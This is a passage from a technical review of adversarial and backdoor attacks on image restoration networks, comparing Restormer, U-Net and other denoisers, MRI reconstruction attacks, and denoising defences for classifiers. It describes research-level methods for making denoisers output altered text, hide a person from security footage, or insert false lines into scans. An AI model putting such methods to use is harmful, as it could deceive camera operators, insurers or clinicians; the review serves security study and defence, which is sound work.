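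The main results are for Xformer, a denoiser built from transformer blocks:

| Pictures | Change | Measure | Denoised, no attack | Denoised, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in real scenes (404 crops) | Different words | Similarity to the altered text, higher is closer | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Characters pasted onto photographs | Different digits and letters | Similarity to the altered text, higher is closer | 0.15 | 0.75 |
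| Photographs with edited objects | Objects added, removed or recoloured | CLIP similarity to the editing instruction, higher is closer | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Stylised photographs | Colours and textures | Difference in style, lower is closer | 23.75 | 9.10 |

The text results are the best evidence that an untampered denoiser can return different content. A text-recognition program read each output, and the score reflects the longest sequence of text that its reading shares with the altered version. Real scenes scored 0.57 before the attack, presumably because many of the original and altered words were already similar. Pasted characters started at 0.15, so their rise to 0.75 is stronger evidence. Averaged over all four denoisers, the scores after the attack were 0.80 for real scenes and 0.68 for pasted characters. In one published illustration, "Bookshop" becomes "Intended", which a person can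 easily read.

In a further test, larger characters scored higher, with 0.73 for the largest and 0.54 for the smallest. This may just be because the text-recognition program reads large characters more reliably.

The attack showed almost no success at changing objects. The attacked outputs matched the editing instruction hardly any better than the originals did, as scored by CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions. The outputs did change, since their PSNR fell from 36.60 to 26.75 dB, but PSNR doesn't show whether they changed as intended. CLIP may also be a poor measure here, because the outputs were compared with an instruction, such as to add a dog, rather than a description of a picture with a dog in it. The table also has no CLIP score for the edited pictures themselves, which would show how high a successful attack could score.

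The noise is another possible explanation. The paper gives the same noise level for all four sets, but the noisy pictures in this set have a PSNR of 34.56 dB, compared with about 24 dB in the others. An error of about 5 grey levels leaves little ambiguity about what a picture shows, so the attack may have had less ambiguity to exploit. The perturbation in this set averaged about 5.5 grey levels, slightly more than the noise that was supposed to conceal it.

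The style result is also hard to interpret because ordinary denoising alone improved the score from 74.58 for the clean pictures to 23.75, a bigger improvement than the attack then added. The score therefore does not reliably show a deliberate change in style. Even a deliberate change of style would leave the people and objects in a picture as they were.

### How much of the change is already in the input?

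For text, the perturbation was larger than the word "imperceptible" suggests. In the real scenes it averaged about 9 grey levels for Xformer, compared with about 6 for I-FGSM. It was probably still less conspicuous than I-FGSM's perturbation, because it scored better on LPIPS (0.02 against 0.08).

An average over the whole picture can also hide a strong local change, and the false text occupies only part of each crop. An average of 9 levels over the crop would allow a change of about 50 levels throughout a thirtieth of its area. By the earlier calculation for two possible versions of a picture, it takes a change of 50 levels to make even an ideal denoiser undecided between letters and a background 100 levels apart. The attack may therefore partly draw the new letters into the noisy picture and leave the denoiser to clean them up.

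A simple check would be to run the text-recognition program on the perturbed noisy picture before denoising. Li and colleagues made the corresponding check in the classification experiment and found that part of the effect was already present. They report no score for text at that stage in their tables. When they removed L_small, the text score rose to 0.92, but the text had visibly changed before denoising.

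Removing the other losses shows what produces the new text. These figures are also for Xformer on the real scenes:

| Losses in use | Similarity to altered text | LPIPS of output |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Without L_shared | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Without L_reference | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Without L_small | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Without an attack the score is 0.57. L_reference and L_small together raise it to 0.73, well over half of the full improvement. L_shared with L_small lowers it to 0.50 and makes the picture much worse. This is to be expected, because reducing what the output shares with the original moves it away from the old word but not towards any particular new one. The mutual-information loss that gives the attack its name helps, but most of the improvement comes from the altered reference picture.

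Li and colleagues also tested CosPGD, an older pixel-level attack, with an altered picture as its target. It scored only 0.12, lower than unattacked pictures, and they acknowledge that it still behaved like an attack meant to reduce quality. This makes it a weak comparison, and their own method without L_shared is a better guide to how a plain targeted attack performs.

### A false line in a medical scan

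Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) later used a target picture without a mutual-information loss in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*. They attacked two kinds of network that reconstruct MRI images from shortened scans, a U-Net and VarNet. They took the network's normal output, drew a short white line in the middle, and searched for a small change to the raw scanner data that would make the line appear in the network's output.

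Their objective is the sum of two errors. The first compares the attacked output with the picture containing the line, inside a mask around the line. The second compares the attacked output with the network's normal output, outside the mask. Each error is averaged over its own region, so the small region with the line counts as much as the rest of the image. The attacker doesn't need a true image of the patient, because the target is an edited copy of the normal output. That makes the method more practical than ObsAtk or the published experiments with MIGA, both of which used the clean picture.

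The researchers made simple images from the raw data before and after the change and compared them. The average PSNR between the two versions was at least 50 dB in every test, so they would look identical to a person. The reconstructions differed much more. For VarNet on brain scans, the normal and attacked outputs had a PSNR of 41.7 dB and an SSIM of 0.98, which is consistent with a small local addition. For the U-Net on brain scans, the figures were 26.0 dB and 0.68. A short line affects only a small share of the windows that SSIM compares, so in many of the U-Net's brain images the attack must have disturbed much more than the area around the line.

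Buğday and colleagues judge the attack successful mainly because the objective was almost always below about 10⁻⁸. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the pixel values, since an error that is negligible on one scale can be large on another. They do not count how many images show a convincing line. They suggest copying real abnormalities, such as a torn meniscus, from one patient's scan into another's, but so far they have tested only lines.

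MRI is also an easier target than ordinary denoising, because incomplete measurements make a network unstable. The experiment shows that a target picture is enough to insert a detail into the output of an untampered network, but not that a perturbation this small could do the same to a camera's denoiser.

### Steering a generative decoder

Larger changes of content are possible when a network generates most of the picture itself. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) concerns systems that send a picture as a compact code, which a network at the receiving end uses to rebuild the picture. An attacker who intercepts the code can alter it. One attack uses a latent diffusion model, a generative network that works on such codes, to produce a new code from a short description. The receiver's network then returned plausible pictures of a tiger, a ship or a green apple, depending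 on the description. Another attack uses gradients to adjust the existing code. It steered the output of four different coding networks towards dogs or a tiger while keeping textures and backgrounds realistic.

These attackers have far more freedom than someone who attacks a denoiser. The code isn't a picture, so they don't need to make it look like an unaltered original. The decoder also has no noisy photograph to work from and builds whatever the code specifies. A restoration network that relies heavily on a generative model might be easier to steer than one trained with a reconstruction loss alone, because it is built to add realistic detail that the input lacks. But these experiments did not test restoration, so they don't show how much easier it would be.

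### What the attacker needs

ObsAtk, denoising-PGD, MIGA and the MRI attack all use the network's gradients. The four denoisers in the MIGA experiments are public, but copying a network from a commercial camera may be much harder.

An attacker can sometimes compute the perturbation on a similar network instead of the target. Li and colleagues computed perturbations for two other denoisers and applied them to Restormer, where classification accuracy fell to 36 and 31 per cent. However, they used the same classifier throughout, and the perturbations contained patterns aimed at it. The test shows that an attacker who has the classifier doesn't need the exact denoiser. Li and colleagues did not report whether altered text also carries over from one denoiser to another, which would matter more to someone trying to deceive a human reader.

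The attacker also needs the digital picture, including its noise. Each perturbation is computed for one noisy picture. A sensor produces new random noise in every exposure, so an attacker cannot prepare the perturbation before the camera takes the picture. Inside a camera, they would have to compute it between exposure and restoration, and again for every frame of a video.

Software that accepts files from outside remains the more realistic target, such as an insurer's program that automatically denoises customers' photographs. Someone who controls the whole file could edit the photograph directly, which is simpler and works with any network, but attacking the denoiser allows the file to look normal when it arrives and show the false content only after processing. A person who checks the upload sees the original number on a document, while the text-recognition program receives a different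 one. This advantage disappears if the noisy file already shows the new characters, which is why it matters that the text scores before denoising are missing.

As of October 2026, no team appears to have used an object in front of a camera to make an untampered restoration network change what the picture shows. Such an object would have to work with any random noise, and at various distances, angles and light levels. A pattern that depends on differences of a few grey levels between neighbouring pixels would probably not survive the lens, let alone a change of distance. The faint pattern of Jiang and colleagues pushes an untampered network towards a chosen output for many pictures, but it covers the whole frame. The cloak of Zhu and colleagues depends on training the network to recognise it from many angles and distances. An attacker without access to the training has to find a pattern that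 the network already responds to under all those conditions, and such a pattern may not exist.

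## How do U-Net and Restormer differ under these attacks?

When both networks contain the same backdoor, Restormer usually produces the more convincing false picture. This does not mean that Restormer is easier to attack when an attacker can alter only the input. That attack relies on small input changes causing large changes in an untampered network's output. The studies that measured this sensitivity in Restormer compared it with other recent networks, not with a plain U-Net.

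### How convincing the false content is

Zhu and colleagues planted the cloak backdoor in a U-Net and a Restormer for each of their four tasks, using the same photographs of the cloaked person throughout. These scores compare the network's fill with the true background behind the cloak:

| Task | PSNR, U-Net (dB) | PSNR, Restormer (dB) | LPIPS, U-Net | LPIPS, Restormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 17.4 | 18.4 | 0.545 | 0.526 |
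| Rain removal | 16.6 | 18.1 | 0.551 | 0.534 |
| Haze removal | 16.3 | 17.2 | 0.518 | 0.522 |
| Raw data to finished picture | 16.9 | 17.8 | 0.512 | 0.495 |

Restormer leads by 0.9 to 1.5 dB. A 1 dB lead means about 11 per cent less error, which for denoising is roughly 31 grey levels instead of 34. Restormer also has better SSIM scores on every task and better LPIPS scores on three. On haze removal, the U-Net's LPIPS score is better by 0.004, which is too little to matter.

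When both networks were trained with all the loss terms, Restormer's fills on the 10,000 held-out pictures were also more realistic, with an FID of 0.67 against the U-Net's 1.05. But the training loss mattered more than the network, because a U-Net trained with all the terms beat a Restormer trained with only the L1 loss on both FID and LPIPS. Restormer also did better than the U-Net when the attacker controlled only the training data, at every share of altered pairs from 1 to 10 per cent.

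The two networks differ less clearly on the footage of a person walking past the camera. With all the loss terms, they had almost the same PSNR and both hid the person from the detector completely, though Restormer still had the better LPIPS. With the L1 loss alone, the detector found the person in about 11 more frames from Restormer than from the U-Net. All the frames came from two clips, so one awkward movement could explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues don't separate the two networks' results in their test with human viewers, so it isn't known whether people find Restormer's fills harder to spot.

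With the stop-sign patch, Restormer's fills again looked more realistic, with an FID of 1.1 against the U-Net's 2.8 when training used all the loss terms. Restormer also did less damage to signs without a patch. But the U-Net removed the signs slightly more completely, which matters because a realistic fill is of little use to an attacker if a recognisable piece of the sign remains. Its inpainting rate was 0.6 percentage points higher with all the loss terms and 3.5 points higher with the L1 loss alone. The Restormer trained with the L1 loss alone was also the worst of the four networks at hiding signs from the detector.

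Restormer's better ordinary performance also helps the attacker. Zhu and colleagues report that their backdoored Restormers outperform the untampered U-Nets on all measures. This slightly overstates the denoising results, where the two tie on PSNR at 33.4 dB and the U-Net's SSIM is higher by 0.002. For rain removal, though, the backdoored Restormer scores 33.8 dB and the untampered U-Net 31.2 dB, so a camera maker who compared the two networks on quality alone would buy the backdoored Restormer.

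### Does a larger receptive field explain the lead?

The largest difference between the designs appeared when Zhu and colleagues moved the patch. They tried it at each position in an 11-by-11 grid on one stop sign. Both networks removed nearly the whole sign when the patch was in any of the central nine positions. With the patch in a corner, Restormer still filled 60 to 80 per cent of the sign, while the U-Net filled less than 20 per cent. Zhu and colleagues think this is probably because transformers such as Restormer have a larger receptive field.

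They do not give the size of either network's receptive field, but the U-Net's can be estimated from the original design. Each 3×3 convolution extends the reach by one position on the map it works on. At full resolution, one position is one pixel of the picture, and after four halvings it is 16 pixels. The encoder has two convolutions at each of five resolutions, if the coarsest level is included, and the decoder has two at each of four. The reach in every direction is therefore

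2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) + 2 × (8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 62 + 30 = 92 pixels,

apart from a few pixels that the halving steps add. This agrees with the original U-Net paper, in which a tile 572 pixels wide gives an output 388 pixels wide, a loss of 92 on each side. The original network has about 31 million parameters. Halving the number of channels in every layer would leave about 7.8 million, the size of Zhu and colleagues' U-Net, so theirs probably has the same layout and the same reach.

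The patch was 16 pixels wide, and the signs in the training data were 50 to 200 pixels wide. A patch at the centre of a sign can influence an area 92 + 16 + 92 = 200 pixels wide, just enough to cover the largest sign. A patch in the corner of a 200-pixel sign can influence only the nearest 108 rows and columns, or 29 per cent of the square that encloses the sign, so no training could make this U-Net remove the rest. But in a sign 100 pixels wide, a patch in the corner can influence every pixel.

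The receptive field can therefore explain the U-Net's failure only if the test sign was large, and the paper does not give its size. Repeating the test with signs of different sizes would help test this explanation. If it is right, the U-Net should do much better in the corners of signs narrower than about 108 pixels. The improvement would probably be gradual as the signs get smaller, because a pixel near the edge of the receptive field has few paths to the output and usually affects it only weakly.

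Another possible explanation is that Restormer learned a better rule from the same training examples. The patch was always at the centre of the sign in those examples, so a network could learn to erase everything within a certain distance of the patch instead of learning to recognise the sign's outline. It would then erase the wrong area when the patch was in a corner.

### How distant pixels influence each other in Restormer

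Restormer can carry information across a picture in two ways, and one of them is ordinary convolution. Each of its blocks contains two successive 3×3 convolutions, which together extend the reach by two positions. The version that Zamir and colleagues published has 8 blocks at full resolution, 12 at half, 12 at a quarter and 8 at an eighth. That gives a reach of

2 × (8·1 + 12·2 + 12·4 + 8·8) = 288 pixels

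in every direction, before counting the layers between the blocks.

Those layers, and four more blocks that refine the picture at the end, bring the total to about 320. Zhu and colleagues used a smaller Restormer, with 6.4 million parameters instead of about 26 million, and its layout may differ. Even with half as many blocks, the convolutions would reach at least about 150 pixels, well beyond the U-Net's 92. The larger receptive field may therefore have little to do with attention, and a deeper convolutional network could have it too.

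The other way is through attention, which uses the same table of mixing weights at every position. Suppose training has produced a channel that responds almost only to the patch. When the patch appears, the table entries for that channel change, which changes the mixing at every pixel, however far from the patch.

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers 0.1 per cent of a 512 by 512 picture, so it could have very little effect on a plain sum over all pixels. Restormer's published code avoids this by scaling each channel to the same overall strength before comparing channels. A channel active in only 256 pixels can then count as much as one active everywhere.

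This mechanism acts on the whole picture. It can signal that a patch is present, but hardly where, because the table holds almost no information about position. The network could combine that signal with local evidence that a pixel belongs to a stop sign, and then remove the sign regardless of where the patch was. This would fit Restormer's success with patches in the corners. A patch on one sign should then also damage a second, unpatched sign in the same picture, but Zhu and colleagues report no test with two signs. A more direct test would be to record the tables for a picture with the patch and use them on the same picture without the patch. If the sign disappeared, attention would be carrying the signal.

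The receptive field is a weaker explanation for the cloak results. The U-Net's reach of about 92 pixels covers the scenery on both sides of a figure 60 pixels wide, but Restormer's fills were still more realistic. A wider view may still help the network match textures from further away. Big-LaMa, the inpainting network that did best in the same comparison, is not a transformer but uses Fourier transforms to cover the whole picture. It is also much larger and received accurate masks, so its success can't be credited to the wider view alone.

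### How easily small changes disturb the networks

Agnihotri and colleagues measured Restormer's sensitivity to its input as early as 2023, when they attacked networks that remove blur. They compared Restormer with two simplified descendants, Baseline and NAFNet. Baseline replaces Restormer's table with a simpler channel attention, which computes one scaling factor for each channel. NAFNet also multiplies feature maps together instead of using activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers.

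They used two attacks that aim only to spoil the picture. PGD, or projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps guided by the gradient, much as ObsAtk does, and trims any change to an input value that exceeds the limit. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, changed the quantity that the attack increases to

Σᵢ cos(ψ(oᵢ), ψ(xᵢ)) · Lᵢ,

where oᵢ and xᵢ are the output and true colours of pixel i, Lᵢ is the pixel's loss, and ψ rescales the colour values to positive numbers that add up to one. The cosine is largest where the two colours still agree. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels that the network still restores well, instead of making bad pixels worse.

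The table gives the PSNR in decibels under CosPGD, which changed each input value by at most about 8 grey levels. In adversarial training, the developers perturbed half of the training pictures so that the network learned to restore those as well.

| Network | No attack | 5 steps | 20 steps | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, 5 steps | Adversarially trained, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
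| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.36 | 7.59 | 30.25 | 24.49 | 21.58 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 10.15 | 7.85 | 30.37 | 15.47 | 12.25 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 8.67 | 5.81 | 29.91 | 17.33 | 12.30 |

With ordinary training, all three networks fail badly. Restormer's typical error rises from about 6 grey levels to 69 after five attack steps and 106 after twenty. NAFNet scores 5.81 dB, which is worse than a blank mid-grey picture would score against any photograph, because mid-grey is never wrong by more than half the brightness scale. The damage is easy to see as ripples around edges in Restormer's and Baseline's output, and as grid patterns and false colours in NAFNet's.

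The networks' robustness ranking depends on the attack and its number of steps. Restormer is more robust than Baseline after five steps but slightly less robust after twenty. Under PGD, NAFNet looks about as robust as Baseline at five and ten steps and clearly less robust only at twenty, whereas CosPGD reveals the difference after three steps. A comparison based on one short attack can therefore rank the networks incorrectly.

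Restormer gained the most from adversarial training, but it lost 1.7 dB on unattacked pictures. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that its attention and greater capacity may explain the gain, though their further experiments cast doubt on the role of attention. In these, they built a network like Baseline, but with NAFNet's simplified channel attention and with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. After adversarial training, this network scored about the same as Restormer without using Restormer's form of attention, reaching 23.90 dB at five steps and 21.85 dB at twenty.

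With ordinary training and five steps, changing only the activation function from ReLU to GELU, a smoother function, lowered the same network's score from 13.87 dB to 6.02 dB. That gap is far larger than the one between Restormer and NAFNet. However, the ReLU network's pictures were blurry, so some of its stability may come from recovering less detail. Results like these make it risky to attribute robustness to transformers or convolutional networks as a class.

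In the CosPGD study, Agnihotri and colleagues also attacked versions of Baseline and NAFNet that remove noise from smartphone photographs, and found them relatively more robust than the versions that remove blur. They plot the scores but don't discuss exact values. The difference fits the earlier argument that missing information makes a network unstable, since blur nearly erases fine detail. The very low scores in the table therefore should not be assumed to apply to a camera's denoiser.

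### Four denoisers under the same attack

The attack of Li and colleagues, MIGA, gives a comparison for denoising itself. These results come from the version in which the attacker has the classifier:

| Denoiser | Accuracy after denoising, no attack | Accuracy on the perturbed picture, not denoised | Accuracy after attack and denoising | PSNR after attack and denoising (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
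| Restormer | 89.85% | 70.62% | 51.54% | 30.77 |
| AFM | 86.43% | 74.92% | 42.99% | 31.28 |
| Xformer | 84.73% | 74.69% | 35.23% | 25.64 |
| PromptIR | 85.77% | 74.46% | 21.31% | 24.20 |

Restormer held up best, better even than AFM, a denoiser trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Under the older I-FGSM attack, however, AFM came first with 70 per cent and Restormer second with 65, while Xformer and PromptIR fell below 40.

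PromptIR came last under both attacks, although it uses the same kind of transformer block as Restormer. It adds learned prompts that adapt it to different kinds of degradation, and it was trained on several kinds at once. Either difference might matter. Because the two networks came out at opposite ends of the table, the block they share does not determine how well a denoiser resists this attack.

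Conditions differed among the four networks. MIGA sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, so it may have been stronger for some denoisers than for others. For AFM, the perturbed noisy picture was closer to the clean one than the ordinary noisy picture was (19.32 dB against 17.65 dB), which suggests that the perturbation removed some of the noise or that the test used weaker noise. The detailed results for altered text, which is better evidence of changed content than a wrong label, cover only Xformer.

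Neither the MIGA experiments nor the two 2023 studies included attacks on a plain U-Net restorer. They also omitted two newer families: state-space networks, which process a picture as a long sequence, and diffusion models, which build up a picture over many denoising steps. Restormer's rank among four denoisers does not show how any of these would rank.

### Does better restoration mean better forgery?

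There is some reason to expect a network that is better at removing rain to be better at erasing a cloak, because both tasks require it to fill in what something hides. Restormer is better than the U-Net at both, but this is only one comparison, and the two networks differ in depth, receptive field, attention and the amount of computation they need.

The results for individual tasks do not show a close link between better restoration and better forgery. On ordinary pictures, Restormer leads the U-Net by 2.3 dB for haze removal and only 0.1 dB for raw conversion, but its lead in filling the area behind the cloak is 0.9 dB for both. Four tasks are too few to rule out a weaker link. Zhu and colleagues also report only one network for each task and design, so repeated training runs would be needed to show how much of a 1 dB difference is chance.

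The similar parameter counts do not make the comparison fair either, because two networks of similar size can need very different amounts of computation. A convolution uses each of its weights once for every position on the feature map. In a 512×512-pixel picture, a weight at full resolution is used 262,144 times, and a weight at the U-Net's coarsest level only 1,024 times. Nearly half of the U-Net's weights are in the two convolutions at that level. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much computation either design needs.

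A better experiment would train several sizes of each design, along with other convolutional and transformer networks, and compare networks that need equal computation. It would include a U-Net with a wider receptive field and a Restormer without its attention tables, to distinguish between the two explanations for the patch results. The most useful comparison would pair a U-Net with a smaller Restormer that restores ordinary pictures equally well. If that Restormer still produced more realistic fills, the cause would be its design rather than its general quality.

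The evidence against a simple link between quality and resistance to altered inputs is stronger. Of the three deblurring networks, NAFNet had the highest PSNR without an attack and the lowest under CosPGD, but Restormer gave the most accurate classifications both before and after MIGA. A developer cannot infer from a network's ordinary scores how it will behave under attack, and so has to test each trained network separately.

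## How does the risk differ from attacks on image classifiers?

An attack on an image classifier changes the label a program gives a picture, while an attack on a restoration network can change the picture itself, so that everyone who looks at it later sees the false version. The comparison below also covers object detectors, which find the objects in a picture and classify each one.

| | Attack on a classifier or detector | Attack that changes content during restoration |
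|---|---|---|
| Output | A label, or boxes with labels | A whole picture |
| Success | A wrong or missing label | False content that looks genuine |
| Who is deceived | A program | Programs and people |
| Evidence left | The recording still shows the object | Traces such as a stray shadow |
| Later systems affected | Those that rely on the label | All that receive the picture |

The right-hand column describes a fully successful attack, and Zhu and colleagues' cloak comes closest to it. MIGA belongs in the left-hand column when it relies on a classifier's gradients, because a person would still recognise the object in the restored picture.

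### An intruder in the yard

Suppose a security camera sends its pictures to a person detector, a guard's monitor and an archive. An intruder could wear a printed patch that stops the detector from recognising people. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) made such a patch work with two cameras and four smartphones. They optimised it against a network that imitates a camera's image signal processor, adjusting the patch to hide people better and the network to make the patch fail.

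The patch keeps the alarm from sounding, but the guard can still see a person in the yard, and so can anyone who plays back the recording. If the operator later learns of the attack, they can run a better detector on the old footage.

A backdoor in the detector has similar limits. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) reports an average success rate of 78 per cent against the CenterNet detector in a transfer-learning test, where a user further trains a network that someone else trained. Detectors that first propose regions and then classify them resisted poisoned data better than those that do both in one step, but an attacker who controlled the training could overcome this resistance with the same small share of poisoned examples. In all these cases the backdoor affects only the detector's output, so the guard's picture stays correct.

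A cloak and a compromised ISP remove the intruder from the picture before it reaches the detector, the guard or the archive, so a second detector helps much less than it does against a patch. If a patch hides its wearer from one detector in 90 per cent of frames and from another in 50 per cent, at least one will detect the person in at least half of the frames. After a removal, both detectors receive a picture without a person. A second detector could still react to a flaw in the fill, such as a blurred outline, but it isn't known how often this would happen because Zhu and colleagues used only YOLO11X in their walking test.

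Searching the archive with a better detector does not avoid the problem, because the archived images have also passed through the compromised network. The operator needs evidence that has not, such as footage from a camera with a different image signal processor, or readings from a heat-based motion sensor or a door contact sensor.

### Why a convincing false picture is harder to produce

A classifier computes a score for each label and chooses the highest. An attacker can cause an error by raising any wrong label's score above the correct one's, and many tiny changes can add up to enough. Suppose the correct label leads by 10 points, and changing one colour value by one grey level can reduce the lead by 0.001. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. If the attacker changes each by one level in the harmful direction, the lead falls by about 49 points, and the label changes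 although no person would notice a difference in the picture.

A false picture has to look right almost everywhere. Even the small cloaked figure in the earlier example covers 10,200 pixels, which must be consistent with one another and with the rest of the scene. A row of bricks has to continue at the same height, for example, and the light has to fall from the same side. A bright line along the edge of the figure would not matter to someone attacking a classifier, but here it could show a guard where the person was.

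Even with classifiers, forcing a specific wrong label is harder than causing any error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest in which teams submitted attacks and defences for classifiers of ordinary photographs. The best attack that aimed for any wrong label fooled the defences 78 per cent of the time on average. The best targeted attack, which had to produce a specified label, succeeded 40 per cent of the time, and every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero. An attacker who wants a restoration network to return a specific false picture has to control much more than one label.

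Restoration networks also have no classes for an attacker to target, so the attacker must supply the false content or, as with the cloak, a rule for making it. Success is harder to check than with a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, because researchers must decide how close the output has to come to the attacker's target. The lack of classes hurts defenders too, because many methods for finding a backdoor in a classifier search for a trigger one class at a time.

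### Are restoration networks naturally more stable?

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) argued in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* that restoration should resist adversarial perturbations better than classification does. A classifier's output jumps from one label to another at a decision boundary, so two almost identical pictures can receive different labels. Restoration is a regression task, in which the network predicts continuous values and has no such boundary. They added that many restoration problems have stable classical methods, which often serve as templates for the networks, so very unstable networks would be surprising.

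They tested how well more than 25 networks, including several based on U-Net, reconstructed signals and images from incomplete measurements. For each network, they searched for the perturbation of limited size that most degraded the result, much as ObsAtk later did for denoisers.

They also ran this search on total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for a picture that fits the measurements and varies as little as possible between neighbouring pixels. Under suitable conditions, this method's error provably grows at most in proportion to the size of the perturbation. Running the search on both the networks and the classical method makes the comparison fairer than that of Antun and colleagues. In every setting, some networks were at least as robust as the classical method.

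One of these experiments used pictures of ellipses and MRI-like measurements. Perturbations of up to 3 per cent of the measurements' size caused almost no visible errors in the networks' output, but larger ones produced false ellipses. When Genzel and colleagues gave the classical method the measurements that had produced false ellipses in one of the networks' output, it produced the same ones. The perturbation had added evidence for these shapes to the data, so the network's sensitivity to small changes does not fully explain the error.

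The networks' training data mattered a great deal. A network trained on noiseless measurements of handwritten digits became highly inaccurate when the perturbation reached about 15 per cent, but the same design trained with random noise did not. Genzel and colleagues did not claim that all networks are stable, and they acknowledged that an error measured over the whole image can miss small details.

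Later results support the argument only in part. The deblurring networks that Agnihotri and colleagues attacked failed badly, possibly because their training pictures contained too little noise. That explanation does not apply to denoisers, which always train with noise, yet perturbations by Ning and colleagues raised DnCNN's typical error by about 10 per cent and DnCNN-B's by about 60 per cent. Untampered denoisers do seem more stable than classifiers, which can get nearly every picture wrong under a strong attack, because most attacks on denoisers leave the scene recognisable. The altered words that MIGA produced show that this stability has limits.

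The argument is not very reassuring about backdoors, and Genzel and colleagues studied only untampered networks. To erase a cloak, a restoration network must learn to distinguish the cloak from everything else. It then contains something like a classifier's decision boundary, although it still outputs a picture.

### A classifier behind a denoiser

When a program denoises a picture before classifying it, the result is

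F(D(y)),

where D is the denoiser and F the classifier. The result can be wrong because D changed the scene content, in which case a good replacement for F would also get it wrong, or because F misreads a faint pattern in D's output, as in MIGA's classification tests.

An attacker who has copies of both networks can treat them as one. With J for the table that records how each output pixel of D responds to each input pixel, the gradient the attacker needs is

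Jᵀ ∇F(D(y)).

The gradient ∇F shows which changes to the denoised picture would mislead the classifier F, and Jᵀ, the transpose of the denoiser's Jacobian, converts them into changes to the noisy input. The denoiser D can protect F only by blocking all the patterns to which F is sensitive. But D also has to let real detail through, and some harmful patterns may pass with it.

Genzel and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They reconstructed each digit from 300 measurements, passed the result to a classifier, and searched for a perturbation that would make the classifier choose a wrong digit. The classifier's accuracy was almost perfect for small perturbations and fell to zero as they grew. In the published example, every reconstruction was still recognisable as a 9. The classifier failed this way whether a network or the classical method made the reconstruction, so even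 a provably stable D does not make the combination of reconstruction and classifier safe.

### Denoisers as a defence

Researchers have nevertheless used denoisers to protect classifiers, because adversarial perturbations often look like noise. The winning defence in the 2017 contest was a denoising U-Net from a Tsinghua University team. It estimated the perturbation and subtracted it from the picture. The team trained it on photographs that they had altered with several known attacks, using the loss

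‖φ(x̂) − φ(x)‖₁,

where x̂ is the denoised picture, x is the clean one, and φ gives the features that a classifier computes in one of its last layers. The denoiser therefore learned to remove whatever would affect the classifier, even if some harmless noise remained.

This defence classified 95.3 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly on average, but only 11.8 per cent under the attack that worked best against it. The entry that held up best under its most damaging attack, at 53.6 per cent, finished 24th because its average was 87.2 per cent. The worst case matters more for security because an attacker can choose the most effective method. The contest also favoured the defenders, because the attackers could not examine or query the defences while preparing their pictures. Kurakin and colleagues note that denoising defences have failed against attackers who know about them.

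In a more recent test, a denoising defense had little success even without such an attacker. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, placed a very small autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, in front of the object detector YOLOv5. They disturbed 999 pictures of vehicles with Perlin noise, an artificial texture often used in computer graphics. They then measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds, labels and locates objects correctly.

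| Pictures given to the detector | mAP | mAP, loose match of boxes | mAP, strict match of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With Perlin noise, then autoencoder | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The autoencoder recovered only about 5 per cent of the lost mAP. It helped the detector find roughly where vehicles were but made their exact positions less accurate, probably because it blurred the edges. The researchers did not report how the autoencoder affects undisturbed pictures, so the harm from blurring them is unknown. This is a weak test of denoising as a defence because the autoencoder has a single-layer design and uses a pixel-by-pixel loss. The researchers suggest trying a U-Net and the feature loss of the 2017 winners.

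### A denoiser that misleads the classifier

Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Pasadena*, turned the idea round and made the denoising step itself carry out the attack. Their method replaces each pixel p with a weighted sum of the noisy pixels q around it:

output_p = Σ_q y_q · (M_p a_pq + (1 − M_p) d_pq).

The weights d come from an ordinary denoising network and remove noise. The misleading weights, a, start out equal to d. An optimiser then changes them step by step to increase the classifier's error, with a penalty for moving too far from d. M_p, a value between 0 and 1, sets how much the misleading weights count at each pixel. M is based on an edge detector's output, so the attack concentrates on outlines and leaves smoother areas to the ordinary denoiser.

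In one example, a classifier correctly labelled a noisy night photograph of a moped. Ordinary denoising made the classifier slightly more confident, but when Pasadena denoised the photograph instead, the classifier labelled it "comic book", though a person would still see a moped. Cheng, Guo and colleagues also suggest that people could protect their own photographs from automatic recognition by processing them this way.

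On photographs with added noise of about 25 grey levels, Pasadena fooled each of three classifiers every time when it had access to that classifier. The resulting pictures fooled other classifiers 73 to 81 per cent of the time. Training a classifier to resist perturbations helped little, since Pasadena still succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time against a ResNet50 trained this way.

The results with other classifiers call for some caution because they come from a setting in which the output's SSIM was only about 0.4, roughly the same as for noisy pictures that older attacks had perturbed further. The pictures that fooled other classifiers so often may therefore not have been much cleaner than the noisy originals. At an SSIM of about 0.6, Pasadena still fooled its target classifier every time. Noise alone may also explain some of the other classifiers' errors, because ResNet50 got about a quarter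 of the pictures wrong even under the attack that transferred worst.

A second experiment used small pictures with shot noise, which comes from random variation in the amount of light reaching a sensor. Here SSIM did rise at each noise level. The attack was computed for ResNet-101 and then tried on another classifier, EfficientNet:

| Noise level | SSIM before | SSIM after | ResNet-101 fooled | EfficientNet fooled |
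|---|---|---|---|---|
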